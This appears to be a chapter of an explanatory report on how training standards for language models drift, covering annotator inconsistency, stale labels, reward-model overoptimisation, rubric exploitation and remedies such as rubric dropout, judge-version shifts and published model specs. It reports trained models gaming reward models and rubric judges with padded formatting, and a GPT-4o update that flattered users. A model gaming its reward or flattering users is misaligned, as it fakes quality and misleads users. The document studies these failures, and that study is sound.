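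The participants needed criteria to grade but discovered them by grading, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write the rules first. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they depended on what the model happened to produce. They compare this to the courts, where new cases keep arriving, and recall a Supreme Court justice's 1964 remark that he knew obscenity when he saw it. Their sessions lasted about an hour, so they could not observe what happens over months.

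The comparison with courts doesn't count against written rules, though, because a court that finds a gap in a rule can write an exception, as Cardozo did with Holmes's rule about getting out of the vehicle. Similarly, an annotator who writes down a new criterion and regrades the earlier answers has amended the standard, but if the criterion changes and the only trace is in later labels, the standard has drifted. A written reason also helps a reviewer judge whether a change, such as accepting "most" instead of "all" proper nouns, was a sensible correction or whether the participants lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it.

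Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found the same pattern among 12 people who used language models to score records such as essays and job applications. One asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The researchers then built a tool called Attune, in which a language model compares records in pairs, turns the comparisons into scores, and derives written criteria and rules from the results. The pairwise choices are much like preference labels, but Attune uses them to produce rules that people can read. Users can edit these rules or correct individual scores, and the tool tracks how well its scores match the corrections.

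A developer has to ask annotators about the same answers again to find out whether they have drifted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their preference judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Their standards probably hadn't changed much in three days, so most of the disagreement looks like ordinary inconsistency. A developer who sees different choices a year later therefore can't assume that the annotators have adopted a new standard. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person about the same answer twice, so nobody can measure this inconsistency in those datasets.

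Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but this was not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person had changed their mind. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that individual researchers rate inconsistently than that their standards changed as a group.

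The repeated idea was still useful as a baseline. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's score rose 0.44 points even though the idea hadn't changed, so the 0.29-point gain no longer looked like progress.

### Labels that outlive a policy

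Labels can also go out of date even when the annotators have made no mistakes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels on pairs like the headache one, and 730 favour the doctor answer. The developer then decides to allow advice about painkillers and collects 200 new labels, of which only 54 favour the doctor answer. In the combined data, 784 of 1,200 labels, or 65%, still favour it. A reward model fitted to them would score the doctor answer about 0.63 higher. The developer would need another 800 labels, split the same way as the 200, to make the two scores equal.

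Labels without reasons don't show which of the 730 choices relied on the old policy, so the safest repair is to discard all 1,000 labels, collect new ones, and retrain both the reward model and the language model.

Rationales reduce the number of labels that need correcting. If annotators cited the rule against recommending drugs for 400 of the old labels, the developer can set those aside. That leaves 330 old labels for the doctor and 270 for the aspirin. With the 200 new labels added, 48% favour the doctor, so the aspirin answer has a slight lead. Some annotators will have followed the old rule without mentioning it, and some who mentioned it may have had other reasons too. Showing annotators those 400 pairs again would be better than discarding them, and would still take less work than repeating all 1,000.

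The developer can similarly search stored critiques for those that objected to a drug and run the rewriting step again under the new policy.

Rules are the easiest kind of feedback to correct, since the developer can change "do not recommend drugs" to "recommend only ordinary painkillers, and give the dose" in one line. A program can then recompute the training scores. The model already in use will keep following the old rule until the developer retrains it or puts the new text in its prompt. The edit takes much longer if each prompt has its own rubric, because the old policy may have influenced thousands of separate criteria. Mu and colleagues found that a rule-based reward can sometimes offset outdated labels that have to stay in use.

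### Models that learn to exploit the score

A trained model can learn to score well without getting better, even when the annotators, policy and judge all stay the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to study this. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used the smaller models to optimise a language model's answers, and checked the results with the gold model. Because the gold model never changed, any gap that developed between its scores and the smaller models' scores had to come from the optimisation.

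The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When a smaller model picked the best of many answers, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the language model would normally give. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is largest when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, so all the improvement has gone. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

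Collecting more labels is a slow remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. If the amount of optimisation grows faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the model also starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

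Written rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the models' answers to a separate test. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, and its grades were not used in training.

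On the medical test, the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The models had learned to produce headings and lists that satisfied general criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content. Late in training, every science answer reached the maximum length.

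The stronger judge can make mistakes too, so the gap between the two judges' scores doesn't measure how far quality has fallen. But if one judge were just more generous by a fixed amount, their scores would rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues also checked which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited, and many required substantial content such as comparisons and limitations.

To correct this, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt were still judged by the same criteria, so the program could compare them fairly. The table gives average results for the largest model late in training.

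| Criteria left out | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: gap between judges | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half of the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The medical gains are small, and each result comes from a single training run. Leaving out 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than leaving out none.

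Yang and colleagues think the method works because a model can't rely on a shortcut that earns points only some of the time, but they don't claim to have proved this. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting and the program independently drops each one half the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

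The written standard stays the same under this method, so an auditor can still read it. But a rubric protects against exploitation only if someone also checks the model's answers with a judge that isn't used to train the model.

### When training rewrites the rubric

Another remedy is to fix the criteria that the model exploits. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit.

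Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked correct and used GPT-5.5 to remove the content that each criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave credit to 69.8%.

Their method makes the judge check separately whether the required content is present and supported. It also revises the rubric between stages of training:

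1. A program gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from overtaking an essential one.
2. A language model reads one of the trained model's answers and may propose clearer wording for a criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location".
3. The program accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel's verdicts on other answers, and if a separate review finds that the original requirement hasn't changed.

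During training, the method revised 45.2% of the criteria for one set of medical conversations, 29.8% for questions about medical research and 60.6% for dental images. A small model trained this way scored 13.02 on a hard medical test, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric.

Most of the benefit from revising the rubrics didn't carry over to a new model. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the finished medical rubric, its score rose only from 8.83 to 9.04. They suggest that the revisions had helped by responding to the model's errors as they arose. The final wording may still be clearer to a human reader.

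The review is meant to catch any change in the standard itself. In the published setup, though, GPT-5.4-mini judges responses during training, writes the revisions, reviews them and serves as the reference panel. These roles use separate calls with different instructions, but an error the model makes in all of them could pass every check. If it treated mentioning regional differences as equivalent to asking where the patient lived, the reviewer might approve wording that made this part of the standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the general problem "meta-evaluation drift", in which models that grade each other can become more consistent while moving away from human judgement.

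Fan and Yoon provide two ways to notice such a change. They used a different model, GPT-5.5, for the final tests, and the original rubric remains available for comparison. The original medical criteria came from physicians, so physicians could compare a sample of the revisions with the originals and reject any that changed the requirement. The published procedure doesn't include this step.

### A new judge with the same instructions

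A developer who replaces the judge can change how a standard is applied, even if its wording stays the same. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave different versions of the same models an identical review form for papers submitted to a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended acceptance 52 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. Telling both versions to accept about 30% of papers did not close the gap.

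The written reviews helped Guo find out why the newer version was harsher. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and asked each version to rate both sets. On average across the two raters, the newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points. After a neutral rewrite, the newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version's. Another model checked a sample against the papers and found that most of the weaknesses from both versions were real. The newer version had apparently found more faults, and the review form didn't specify how many faults a good paper may have. A score alone would have shown that the judge had become harsher, but not this likely cause.

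Newer judges aren't always harsher. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that severity in essay scoring shifted in all five version changes it examined, with no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open models on research proposals and distinguish changes that need different repairs:

- If the new judge scores everything higher or lower but keeps the same order, the developer can adjust the scale. A new version of Qwen mostly did this, becoming more lenient.
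- If the order changes, no adjustment to the old scores can restore it, so the developer has to score the answers again.
- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it for that task. A new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals one score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each.

These differences also affect training. When a program compares each answer's score with its group's average, adding one point to every score changes nothing. If the order of the scores changes, different answers are rewarded, and if all the scores in a group are identical, the model learns nothing from them. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to identify which kind of change has occurred.

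A developer also needs to know whether the judge or the trained model has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human labels and having the current judge score them regularly. The trained model can't affect these answers, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In tests with a real change of judge, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. Repeatedly applying an ordinary statistical test, which is common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

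The human labels in such a set can also go out of date. If the developer changes the policy on painkillers, a judge that correctly applies the new policy will seem to have drifted until someone relabels the headache answers.

### Published revisions

Accumulation is easiest to see in dated documents that companies publish and revise. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has kept earlier versions online, so readers can compare the wording. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people to rank answers to questions about values and explain their rankings. It looked for places where their views differed from the Model Spec, rewrote some passages, and gave reasons for rejecting other proposals, including one about political content tailored to individuals. With rankings alone, OpenAI would have had to guess which sentence people objected to.

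Another revision, in October 2025, followed reports that ChatGPT had reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added examples of answers that acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing a false belief. It also added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people. OpenAI's published reason was to make existing aims more explicit. Outsiders can connect the revision to this kind of case, but they can't examine the users' conversations, which are private.

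A published standard also helps show when a model has drifted from it. In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of training too narrowly on feedback from one point in time. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a principle against flattering users, so critics could point to the sentence the model had violated, and it was the model that OpenAI had to correct.

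Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 that was mostly a list of short principles. In January 2026 it replaced this with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it thought a model that understood the reasons would do better in situations nobody had foreseen. In one of the new document's examples, which is close to the headache case, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Anthropic gives this as a hypothetical example, not as a recorded case that led to the change.

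Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and Claude models. Each company still makes the final decision about its own document. A user who thinks a principle is wrong can quote it and argue for an exception, but unlike a court hearing an appeal, neither company has to rule on the objection.
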